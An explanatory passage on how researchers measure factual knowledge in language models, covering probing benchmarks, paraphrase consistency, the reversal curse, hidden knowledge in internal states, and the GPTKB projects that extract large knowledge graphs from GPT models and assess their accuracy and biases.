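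Dong and colleagues' score agreed with human judgements of 410 facts better than LAMA's did, with rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.17 respectively. But a high ratio doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the correct answer's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, it has grown a hundredfold, but the model will still usually give a different answer.

### Guesses from names and nearby words

A model's answer can depend strongly on the subject and still be a guess. *E-BERT* (2019) reports that BERT-base correctly gives French as the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, but gives Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname. Removing the name would change both answers, but neither answer has to come from a fact about the person.

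To measure this effect, the paper removes LAMA questions with helpful names. One filter deletes questions whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. The other has BERT complete sentences like "Jean is a common name in the following language:" and deletes the question about Jean Marais's language if French is among the top three answers. BERT-base's score on the factual parts of LAMA fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. The filters remove questions that BERT could have answered by guessing from the name, but they don't show that it guessed. BERT may well have learned Marais's language from text.

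A model can also use the words around a gap as a shortcut to the answer. In *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) hid different words in Wikipedia sentences and measured the drop in the correct answer's score, which was the reciprocal of its rank among the model's predictions (1 for first place, 0.5 for second). For BERT-large, hiding the words nearest the gap lowered the score by 0.41 on average. Hiding the words that most often occur with the answer lowered it by 0.18, hiding the words for the subject and relation, which determine the fact, lowered it by 0.16, and hiding random words lowered it by 0.10. The models did better on template questions about facts for which they had relied more on the subject and relation.

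Solved examples in a prompt, such as those in KAMEL, provide another kind of cue, mainly about the type of answer expected. Cao and colleagues found that an example like "Obama was born in Hawaii" helped BERT-large recognise that the answer should be a place, but not which place.

### Rewording the question

If a model has stored a fact in a form that doesn't depend on particular words, paraphrases should get the same answer. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this with ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 relations. "*Homeland* premiered on" and "*Homeland* originally aired on", for example, should both lead to the television network Showtime. For a triple with $n$ templates, consistency is the share of template pairs that get the same answer:

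$$
C = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{k<l} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{o}_k = \hat{o}_l\big],
$$

where $\hat{o}_k$ is the answer to template $k$. If three of five templates lead to Showtime and two to NBC, four of the ten pairs agree and consistency is 40%. The answers don't have to be correct.

BERT-large was 61.1% consistent, even though Elazar and colleagues made the task easier by limiting its choices to the objects that occur with each relation. The share of triples counted as known depended on how many templates the model had to get right. It answered LAMA's template correctly for 48.1% of the triples, at least one template for 65.7%, and every template for only 29.5%.

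Consistency alone is weak evidence that a model has stored a fact, since a program that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) translated ParaRel into 45 languages and found considerably lower consistency outside English.

Wording also affects models that are newer and larger than BERT. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) paraphrased only the wrong options in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test. This lowered the accuracy of models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters by about 12% to 13%, and frontier models were sensitive to phrasing too.

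Saynova and colleagues combine consistency with the checks for guessing. They treat an answer as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. They then look for cues in the name or template, and use Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model could have memorised the fact. They examined 1,209 questions that GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, had answered correctly. Other researchers had used these questions to find where the network stores facts. The model had probably relied on shallow cues in 510 of them, and 365 concerned facts that were probably too obscure for it to have memorised. Patching gave different results for guesses and recalled facts, so a study that mixes them may locate the parts of the network used for guessing as well as the stored facts.

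### The reversal curse

Paraphrased prompts usually give the subject and ask for the object. A model that answers them correctly can still fail when given the object and asked for the subject. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes an experiment that used invented celebrities, so that the models couldn't have seen the facts before. Some training sentences always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others, about different people, always put the description first. When the researchers gave the trained models a description from a name-first sentence, the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

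In a knowledge graph, the single triple (Daphne Barrington, director of, A Journey Through Time) answers both what Barrington directed and who directed the film. When a language model answers one of these questions correctly, that is no evidence that it can answer the other, so a test has to check each separately. Reverse links are also missing from a graph that researchers extracted from GPT-4.1.

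Later work traced the problem to how models are trained. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, scored 0% on a reversal task, while GLM, which learns by filling in missing passages, scored about 80%. A modified training method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that the reversal problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts appear rarely and may never appear in the opposite order. They trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact, so that "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would also appear as "Warsaw in born was Marie Curie". The models did much better on reversal tasks. The failure therefore seems to come from the usual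 training method rather than from an inherent limit of neural networks.

### Facts that a model can rank but not state

All these tests judge a model by its outputs. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether hidden states contain facts that the outputs don't reveal. For this they needed a definition of knowledge that applies to both. They define it as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and let $S$ be some way of using the model to score an answer. Then

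$$
K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big].
$$

A model's degree of knowledge of a fact, $K$, is the average of $K_q$ over all phrasings of the question, and its knowledge is perfect if $K = 1$. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal computations gives a higher average $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities.

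Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions made from Wikidata triples. They chose four relations whose objects are hard to guess: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct one if it was missing, and used another language model to grade them all. They gave each answer three external scores: its probability, its probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear classifier, trained on separate questions, that takes as input the model's hidden state after it has processed the question and answer.

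One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of answer | Probability of "True" | Internal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
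| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking by the answer's probability places the correct answer higher in three pairs, so $K_q = 3/8$. The "True" score does so in five pairs, and the internal classifier in all eight. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

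The classifier beat every external score for all three models and all four relations, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% when the answer's probability also had to be below 1%.

This limits what repeated sampling can achieve. Taking the model's most likely token at each step gave 21.2% accuracy, and letting the classifier choose among the sampled answers raised it to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

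How much of the gap is hidden knowledge depends on whether the comparison is fair. The definition covers every possible external score, but the study tried only three, and a better one could narrow the gap, as the "True" score did for Llama. The classifier was also trained on labelled answers, unlike the external scores. It may have learned some general patterns about authors or manufacturers, as trained prompts did, although the hard-to-guess relations make this less likely. Gekhman and colleagues used only one phrasing per question, and they kept to fairly small models because they had to generate and mark so many answers.

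### Knowledge or belief

These studies disagree about when a model "knows" a fact, and each definition requires its own measurement:

| A model knows a fact if... | Measurement |
|---|---|
| it fills in the missing object (Petroni and colleagues) | one template and the correct answer |
| it does so in every wording (the strictest of Elazar and colleagues' scores) | many paraphrases |
| the subject and relation make the correct object more likely (Dong and colleagues) | probabilities with and without each of them |
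| it recalls the fact without guessing (Saynova and colleagues) | paraphrases, checks for cues and an estimate of what it memorised |
| it ranks correct answers above wrong ones (Gekhman and colleagues) | many candidate answers and a way to score them |

The main disagreement is over whether recognising an answer is enough to count as knowing it. Gemma counts as knowing who makes the Volvo B58 under Gekhman and colleagues' definition but not under Petroni and colleagues'. There is less disagreement about guessing, which Saynova and colleagues report most scholars would exclude from knowledge. None of the definitions requires the model to know related facts, though Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that knowing Paris is the capital of France may also involve knowing that Paris is in France.

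A belief, unlike knowledge, can be false. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital however the question is worded might believe it, but doesn't know it. Dong and colleagues note that some researchers have therefore measured belief by consistency across paraphrases, but the bishop prompt shows why consistency isn't sufficient.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a more demanding test. It draws on a view in philosophy called interpretationism, according to which a system has beliefs if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets.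 They then tried to explain all 16 with a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision $j$,

$$
\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z),
$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ describe how that decision depends on the belief. They inferred $z$ from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. They were much worse for weaker models.

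Critics object to attributing beliefs to language models because models contradict themselves when someone reframes a problem and state probabilities that break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder reply that people do both, and they found fewer such contradictions in the most capable models.

Their experiments concern uncertain cases described in the prompt, not facts stored in the weights. They also found that a model's degree of belief changes as it writes out its reasoning, so it can be useful to attribute a belief to one run of a model rather than to its weights. To apply their test to a triple, a researcher would ask a model where Marie Curie was born, how likely it is that she was born in Warsaw, whether to bet on it and what to put on a commemorative plaque, then check whether a single degree of belief predicts all the replies.

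## Extracting a model's own graph by repeated questioning

Factual probes can only test facts that a researcher has thought of. An extracted graph avoids this limit because the facts come from the model. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) describes the basic procedure. A researcher asks the model for everything it can state about one entity, then asks about the entities named in the reply, and so on.

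### Growing a graph from one entity

Cohen, Geva and colleagues introduced the idea in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023) and tried it on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They began with a seed entity, such as Alan Turing, and asked the model which relations apply to it, giving seven other entities with their Wikidata relations as solved examples. For each relation the model listed, they then asked for the objects. "Educated at", for example, led to King's College and Sherborne School, which could become subjects in the next round.

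GPT-3 often produced wrong objects, so Cohen and colleagues taught it to decline to answer by adding questions it had answered wrongly to the prompt, each with the answer "Don't know". For example, if GPT-3 had named the basketball player Klay Thompson as Bill Clinton's child, they could add the question about Clinton's children. They also had the model rephrase the names of entities and relations, asked again with each version, and kept only objects that came up under at least two wordings of the relation.

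Across 100 seed entities, these measures raised the share of correct triples from 54.6% to 83.3% after one round and from 43.4% to 82.0% after two. Some triples used relations that Wikidata lacked, such as (Boston Celtics, championships, 17). Cohen and colleagues stopped after two rounds. Each further round needs many more calls to a paid service, and one wrong object can lead to a branch of wrong triples.

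### GPTKB

Hu and colleagues made the method cheap enough to run on millions of entities. Instead of asking about each relation separately, they asked for all the triples about an entity at once. Their procedure, GPTKB, has four steps:

1. Give the model the name of one entity and ask for all the facts it knows about it, as triples. At least one triple must state the entity's class, as in (Vienna, instanceOf, City).
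2. Have the model pick out the named entities among the objects, such as MIT, and set aside dates, numbers and long phrases.
3. Put the named entities that are new in a queue, take the next one as the subject, and return to step 1.
4. When the questioning ends, merge duplicate relations, classes and entities.

The questioning started from Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who anticipated hyperlinks, and reached MIT after one link, Alan Turing after two and Kyoto after three. Step 2 keeps it from drifting into translations and facts about words, as it did in early attempts without a good filter.

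The prompt also suggests giving 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. Without this guidance, replies about Einstein and about obscure people were too similar in length. But the suggested numbers seem to have influenced how many facts the model gave. In the finished graph, 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50, and most of the others are close to one of these two values. The number of triples about an entity is therefore a poor measure of how much the model knows about it.

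Hu and colleagues ran GPTKB on GPT-4o-mini and stopped it after ten layers, reaching entities up to ten steps from the seed. They had asked about 5.8 million entities and received 101 million triples for 2.9 million of them. OpenAI's service accepts large batches of requests, so the run took only 27 hours. It cost $3,500, including trials.

A second graph came from GPT-4.1, a stronger model. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this run also stopped after ten layers and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities in 18 days for $14,136. It needed more than 9 million calls to the model, according to *Introducing GPTKB to the Semantic Web* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues).

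### Merging duplicates afterwards

GPT-4o-mini had used 788,000 different names for relations, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf" for the same one. To merge duplicates, Hu and colleagues used a program that turns each name into a list of numbers, so that names with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared each name with all the more frequent ones and merged it into the most similar if the similarity was above a threshold.

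The threshold for a relation $r$ depends on $f(r)$, the number of times it occurs:

$$
\tau(r) = \min\left(0.95,\ \max\left(0.75,\ 1.4 \cdot \frac{\log f(r)}{\log f_{\max}}\right)\right),
$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the count for the most frequent relation. A similarity of 1 is the maximum. In GPTKB the most frequent relation is "instance_of", with about 3.1 million triples, so a relation that occurs 10,000 times has a threshold of

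$$
1.4 \cdot \frac{\log 10{,}000}{\log 3{,}100{,}000} \approx 0.86.
$$

The threshold stays at 0.95 for relation names that occur more than about 25,000 times, so a common relation is merged into another only if their names are nearly identical in meaning. This is sensible, because a wrong merge there would change tens of thousands of triples. For names that occur fewer than about 3,000 times, the threshold stays at 0.75. The graph has 101 million triples, so at most about 34,000 of its 788,000 names can occur more often than that. The threshold is therefore 0.75 for at least 95% of the names.

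This reduced the number of relations to 567,000, which must still include many duplicates. The same procedure cut the classes from 103,000 to 4,715, and the model then arranged these in a hierarchy.

Comparing every pair among millions of entities would take too long, so Hu and colleagues looked for duplicates only among people with the same date of birth. They treated two entries as one person if the names had a similarity above 0.85 and 30% of the triples were identical. This can merge "John F. Kennedy" with "John Fitzgerald Kennedy", but rivers were not checked, so the graph still has separate entries for "River Elbe", "Elbe River" and "The Elbe River".

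### Telling entities apart

The opposite mistake, merging different entities into one, is harder to repair. GPTKB identifies an entity by its name alone, so facts about Munich, the city, and *Munich*, the 2005 film, go into the same entry, and comparing names afterwards cannot separate them. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) therefore introduces GPTKB 2.0, which decides what each name refers to as soon as it appears. Like Wikidata, it gives every entity a code, a label, a description and a list of aliases.

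Suppose the graph already contains Munich, described as the capital of Bavaria, and the model produces the triple (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich). The software finds the five existing entities with the most similar names and shows the model their descriptions together with the new triple. The model can choose one of the five, reply that none fits, or reply that it is unsure. Munich is a film in this triple, so "none" is correct. The model then writes a short description of the film, and the software creates a new entity. When the film reaches the front of the queue, the prompt includes this description so that the model doesn't answer with facts about the city.

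Five candidates are too few for some names. The graph has 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", at many different universities. So before creating a new entity, the software searches again among entities with exactly the same name and shows the model the five with the most similar descriptions. Hu and colleagues also built a smaller graph without this extra search. In 22 of the 100 cases they examined where a name belonged to an existing entity, the graph had more than one entry for that entity.

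Processing many names at once can create duplicates too. If the software checks "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same time and neither is in the graph yet, both become entities. To prevent this, GPTKB 2.0 holds back similar names until one of them has been processed. It lifts this restriction for names it has already processed more than 50 times.

When the model chooses an existing entity, the new name becomes an alias of that entity. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a website where anyone can inspect these decisions. For instance, it records that "The Big Apple" in the triple (Emerald City, contrastsWith, The Big Apple) became an alias of New York City. The United States has 128 names in the graph.

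The process reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. For example, a version of the graph that identifies entities by name alone lists 365 members of the eurozone, which has 21, while GPTKB 2.0 lists 30. That is still too many, partly because GPTKB 2.0 sometimes treats a country and its government as separate entities.

Hu and colleagues checked samples of 100 decisions by hand. When the software merged a mention into an existing entity, it was right 98% of the time if the names matched and 91% if they differed. One mistake merged two women called Eleonora Gonzaga who lived a century apart. All 100 pairs of same-named entities that the software kept separate were different things. Five of 100 entities had a duplicate under a similar name, and the check would have missed duplicates with very different names.

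| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that states the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Relations after merging | 567,000 | 381,000 | 208,000 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |

GPTKB 2.0 took 70 days because it made 47.7 million calls, many of which had to wait for earlier decisions. It cost less than GPTKB v1.5 partly because a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, picked out the named entities and matched them.

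### GPTKB Studio and its error rates

Each of these graphs came from a single run in English. GPTKB Studio, a web tool released in November 2026, lets anyone build a smaller graph. The user chooses a model, a topic, a seed entity and a language, sets limits on time and cost, and watches the graph grow. The tool uses GPTKB 2.0's method and queries the model only about entities that belong to the topic.

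To measure its errors, one of the researchers marked a sample of decisions without seeing which version of the software had made them:

| Decision | Correct | 95% confidence interval | Decisions checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging a name into an existing entity | 78% | 66–89% | 61 |
| Declaring an entity new | 82% | 69–95% | 55 |
| Separating named entities from other objects | 85% | 75–95% | 68 |

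Roughly one merge in five was wrong, usually because the two things were related but distinct. In a German run, for example, the tool merged "Sonnengott" (sun god) into Shamash, one particular sun god. These rates are clearly worse than those of GPTKB 2.0. The test runs used smaller, openly available models, some runs were in German or Italian, and the two evaluations drew their samples differently. It isn't clear how much each difference mattered.

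Users can reduce wrong merges by requiring names to be more similar before the tool offers them as a match. On the topic of ancient Babylon, this raised the share of correct merges from 73% to 87%. It also left more duplicates, and the number of entities rose from 662 to 1,104.

Disambiguation is also slow. It takes about eight times as many model calls per triple, and it increased the time to build the Babylon graph from 42 minutes to almost four and a half hours. But with disambiguation, Giordano and colleagues found no duplicates among 69 pairs of similarly named entities, compared with 4 among 68 pairs without it.

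### Runs that never finish

The questioning should end once the queue is empty, but none of the large runs got that far. In GPTKB 2.0, for instance, the model had been asked about only about 1 million of the 1.6 million entities. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) therefore tested the original method on three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, a German stock market index. The model was prompted to return an empty list for anything off topic.

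With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, all ten runs on each topic finished. A Babylon run took about three hours. Other models and languages did less well on the same topic, and Giordano and Razniewski stopped the unfinished runs after 96 hours:

| Model | Prompt language | Runs finished | Average number of entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | English | 10 of 10 | 1,670 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Ten languages, one run each | 7 of 10 | 3,896 |
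| gpt-oss-120b | English | 2 of 2 | 960 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | English | 2 of 2 | 737 |
| Llama 4 Scout | English | 0 of 2 | 440,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | English | 0 of 2 | 190,000 |
| Teuken 7B | English | 0 of 2 | 5,199 |

The runs finished in every language except Italian, German and French. In those three, the model kept producing longer names for entities it had already given, such as "governo di Elam durante il periodo babilonese" (government of Elam during the Babylonian period) after "governo di Elam", and each new name went into the queue as a new entity. A shortage of training text can't explain this, since all three languages are widely used and the runs in less common ones, such as Swedish, finished.

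The models that never finished also had other problems. Llama 4 Scout invented Wikidata-style codes and strayed to Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. Teuken, a European model, kept adding syllables to a king's name, as in "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu", and each extra syllable created another entity.

Whether a run finishes depends on more than the model. In these tests, gpt-oss-120b finished the Babylon topic in about an hour, but in the later tests of GPTKB Studio it was still running at the six-hour limit, with or without disambiguation, while Llama 3.3 70B finished in German and Italian. The set-ups differed, for example in which model picked out the named entities.

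The Babylon runs ended after about 20 layers. From this, Giordano and Razniewski also concluded that if a larger run without a topic stops at layer $n$, it should have finished every topic that it reached by layer $n - 20$. GPTKB and GPTKB v1.5 stopped at layer 10, which by this reasoning is too early to guarantee that they finished any topic.

### How far repeated runs agree

Giordano and Razniewski compared the entities from different runs using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of names that two sets share divided by the number of different names in both together:

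$$
J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.
$$

In their example, one run yields Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another yields Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. The lists contain four different names and share only Hammurabi, so $J = 1/4$. If the two names for the temple counted as one, the similarity would be $2/3$.

To allow for such differences, they also calculated the share of names in each run that have a close match in meaning in the other. In the example, two of the three names in the longer list and both names in the shorter one have a match, so the two shares average 83.3%.

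They applied both measures to the Babylon runs. The variation in size is the standard deviation of the number of entities divided by its mean:

| What differed between the runs | Variation in size | Jaccard similarity | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 0.33 | 58% |
| Seed entity | 10% | 0.33 | 58% |
| Higher randomness setting | 8% | 0.32 | 57% |
| Model (only those that finished) | 43% | 0.27 | 50% |
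| Language (after translation into English) | 90% | 0.06 | 28% |

Repeated runs produced graphs of similar size but rather different content. Even with identical settings, two runs shared only a third of their names. Starting from another seed or adding randomness made almost no further difference. The figures for languages partly reflect the automatic translation, which can give the same entity several English names.

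Agreement was higher for popular entities. The Jaccard similarity was 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most facts in Wikidata and 0.22 for entities that Wikidata lacks.

Different names explain only some of the disagreement between runs. Giordano and Razniewski examined 20 entities that one run had found and another had apparently missed. Five were in the other run under a slightly different name, and two appeared there as ordinary text rather than named entities. Three were missing because the model had left out the relation that led to them. The other ten were missing because the entity that led to them had never come up, so one early omission can remove everything that would have followed from it. Omissions were common from the start. Ten identical runs began with Hammurabi and got between 14 and 40 triples about him.

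Combining runs gives a more stable result. The ten Babylon runs produced 53,320 different triples, of which 12,738 occurred in at least three runs and only 1,160 in all ten. Giordano and Razniewski published the triples that occurred in at least three runs. This filter removes accidental statements but keeps false statements that the model makes consistently.

### Missing facts and invented ones

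As with factual probes, a better prompt or another run could elicit more facts, so an extracted graph is a lower bound on the true facts that a model can supply. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times with the same prompt. In 52 of the runs it gave about 21 triples each, but together these runs contained 79 different triples. Some were paraphrases of each other, but a single reply evidently still leaves out much of what the model can state. The number of triples also depends on the language of the prompt. Google's Gemma 4 26B gave 63,900 triples about San Francisco in Spanish and 51,200 in English.

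Models may also hold facts that they rarely or never state. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) note that language models often verify statements more reliably than they produce them. A model might therefore confirm a triple that is missing from its graph, much as Gemma's hidden states favoured "Volvo Buses" although the model never gave that answer. To show that a model lacks a fact, a researcher has to ask about it directly.

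Many of the triples are false, so their total number is not a lower bound on what the model knows. GPT-4o-mini invented whole series of fictional characters, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". The method makes this worse because the prompt suggests 5 or 10 facts even for little-known subjects. An invented entity also joins the queue like any other, so the model may go on to invent facts about it. Allowing the model to return an empty list helps, and GPT-4o-mini gave no triples for half of the entities, but Hu and colleagues later estimated that more than 60% of the triples in the first GPTKB were invented. Some entities had over 100,000 triples, nearly all of them false, and this was why the researchers switched to GPT-4.1.

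### Publishing a graph with each model

*Epistemic Twins* (2026) proposes extracted graphs as a third way to study language models, alongside tests with fixed questions and research on the models' internal workings. An "epistemic twin" is a large, readable approximation of a model that people can search without deciding beforehand what to look for. Giordano and colleagues propose that such graphs eventually accompany models as a standard aid to auditing, like today's model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's intended uses and test results.

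Two graphs of the same model can differ in most of their names, so the word "twin" overstates how closely a graph made with present methods resembles the model. A triple also doesn't record how probable the answer was or whether the model would give the same answer if the question were paraphrased. Publishing the number of runs in which each triple occurred would address part of this. An auditor could then use factual probes to test surprising triples that recur.

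## What extracted graphs show about a model's knowledge

Models are poor at describing their own knowledge. In *Mining the Mind* (2025), Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues report that ChatGPT gave no number when they asked how many people it knows, and guessed that it knows more about Chinese entities than Canadian ones. They then ran the same questions as database queries on GPTKB v1.5, the graph extracted from GPT-4.1. The graph contains 1.2 million people and more than three times as many Canadian entities as Chinese ones. These counts describe what GPT-4.1 stated in one run with an English prompt, so some of the patterns may come from the method rather than the model.

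### Topics and languages

People make up about a fifth of the 6.1 million entities in the graph extracted from GPT-4.1. Films and companies follow at about 2% each, then books, songs and fictional characters. In Wikidata, scholarly articles are the largest class, and people account for only 10%. Relations describing what someone or something is known for are also common in the GPT-4.1 graph, where "notableWork" and "notableFor" together occur about 2.5 million times.

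GPT-4.1 also wrote the top levels of the graph's class hierarchy, where it put engineering, mathematics, technology and science at the same level as the humanities and the arts. But in a sample of 1,000 entities, 60.0% belonged to the humanities, 23.8% to the arts and only 0.2% to science. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as a difference between how the model organises knowledge and what it knows. A simpler explanation is that the method covers only named entities, and under its prompt the model is supposed to return nothing for other subjects. This includes films and politicians but excludes entropy and photosynthesis, so the graph would contain little science however much the model knew.

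About 91.5% of the graph's content is in English. When a path leads from an English entity to one in another language, it returns to English only 22.6% of the time, and less than 10% of the time for Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that much of the model's non-English knowledge forms separate clusters. The graph does have such clusters, but they may arise because a Japanese name in the prompt makes a Japanese reply more likely, and that reply supplies more Japanese names. The clusters are therefore not evidence that the network stores the facts separately.

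### Nationality and gender

The graph's nationalities differ greatly from the world's population:

| Nationality | Share in the graph | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| American | 31.5% | 4.3% |
| British | 12.4% | 0.8% |
| French | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| German | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Indian | 3.6% | 18.2% |
| Chinese | about 1% | 17.6% |

The population figures allow only a rough comparison, because the graph includes many dead people and mostly covers people who have been written about. But places show a similar skew, with about 32% of the graph's cities in the United States. English training text probably explains much of this, and the English prompt may add to it, since the prompt's language strongly affected the content of the smaller Babylon graphs.

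More surprisingly, the graph has more triples that give someone's gender as female (196,000) than as male (168,000), while Wikidata has about one woman for every five men. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the difference to deliberate correction of gender bias during training. But GPT-4.1's output includes a gender for only about 22% of people, and it may include one more often for women.

The first GPTKB, extracted from GPT-4o-mini, supports this alternative. Hu and colleagues found 15,000 female and 8,000 male gender values in it, yet 47% of the first names were male and 37% female. If the same is true of GPT-4.1, its knowledge may cover more men than women after all. The stated genders also follow stereotypes in some jobs, with 39.5 women for every man among nurses and 0.38 among software engineers.

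Ghosh and colleagues also looked for private information. They found phone numbers only for organisations, and religion or sexual orientation mainly where it was relevant to a person's public role. This is reassuring about ordinary prompts, but they note that someone deliberately trying to extract private data might still succeed.

### Dates and the training cutoff

The graph can indicate when a model's training text ends. Ghosh and colleagues collected 2.7 million triples whose object is a date. The number per year drops sharply around June 2024, GPT-4.1's official cutoff. Of the 232 deaths that the model dated to 2024, fewer than 20 fell in June or later. For a model with no published cutoff, such a drop would give only a rough estimate, because people keep writing about events for years and the last months before a cutoff are always thinly covered.

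Two much older years also stand out in the graph, 1753 with 2,934 dates and 1758 with 4,233. Most of these dates are for the first scientific description of a species. Carl Linnaeus published his founding works on naming plants and animals in those years.

### How a judge model checks the triples

Nobody can check 100 million triples by hand, so Hu and colleagues checked samples of 1,000 automatically. For each triple, software searches the web for the subject and object together and collects snippets from the top five results. A second language model then judges whether the snippets support the triple, and must rely on them rather than on its own knowledge. For the first GPTKB, this model was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

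| Judge's verdict | GPTKB (GPT-4o-mini) | GPTKB v1.5 (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 31% | 75.5% |
| Plausible | 61% | 5.0% |
| Implausible | 1% | – |
| False | 7% | 19.5% |

The share of true triples more than doubled, but the share of false ones nearly tripled, which is odd for a stronger model. The main change is that the "plausible" category almost disappeared. GPT-4.1 may make more specific statements, which the judge can confirm or refute from snippets, or the judge may have applied the labels differently. If "plausible" counted as correct, the first graph would score 92% and the second 80.5%. Hu and colleagues evidently don't count it that way, since they later estimated that over 60% of the first graph's triples were invented.

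A smaller comparison is easier to interpret because the same method produced all the figures. Using about 20,000 entities per model, Hu and colleagues could confirm 38% of GPT-4o-mini's triples, 69% of Llama 3.1 70B's and 78% of GPT-4o's. Much of the improvement between the two graphs is therefore probably real.

Hu and colleagues also checked 100 triples from GPTKB v1.5 by hand and found 75% true and 14% false. This supports the judge's overall figure, although a sample of 100 has a margin of error of more than eight points either way. The two checks can also produce similar totals while disagreeing about individual triples. Such judges are more likely to reject a true triple than to accept a false one, according to a test in *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026). The judge in that test, which used longer passages, accepted 91.5% of triples taken from Wikipedia articles but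 only 2.2% after software replaced their objects with ones from other entities.

Ghosh and colleagues contrast the 75% with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and conclude that the model is much less accurate than benchmarks indicate. But the two scores measure different tasks. MMLU is multiple-choice, so the model only has to recognise the right answer, and it can score by guessing. To state a triple, it has to choose what to say and produce the answer itself. MMLU's questions also all have known answers, whereas many triples concern people and films that the web barely covers, and a true triple counts as true only if snippets support it. A researcher could measure how much the format matters by turning a sample of the triples into multiple-choice questions and giving them to the same model.

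### Accuracy by distance and subject

Ghosh and colleagues judged 100 triples from each layer of the graph, where a layer is all the entities the same number of links from the seed. Entities in later layers were less likely to appear in Wikidata, but GPT-4.1's statements about them were about as accurate as its statements about entities near the seed. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy had fallen with distance. The researchers infer that GPT-4.1's reliable knowledge extends well into the long tail, the many entities that texts rarely mention. However, the model could return an empty list for an unfamiliar subject, so this result covers only the obscure entities it described.

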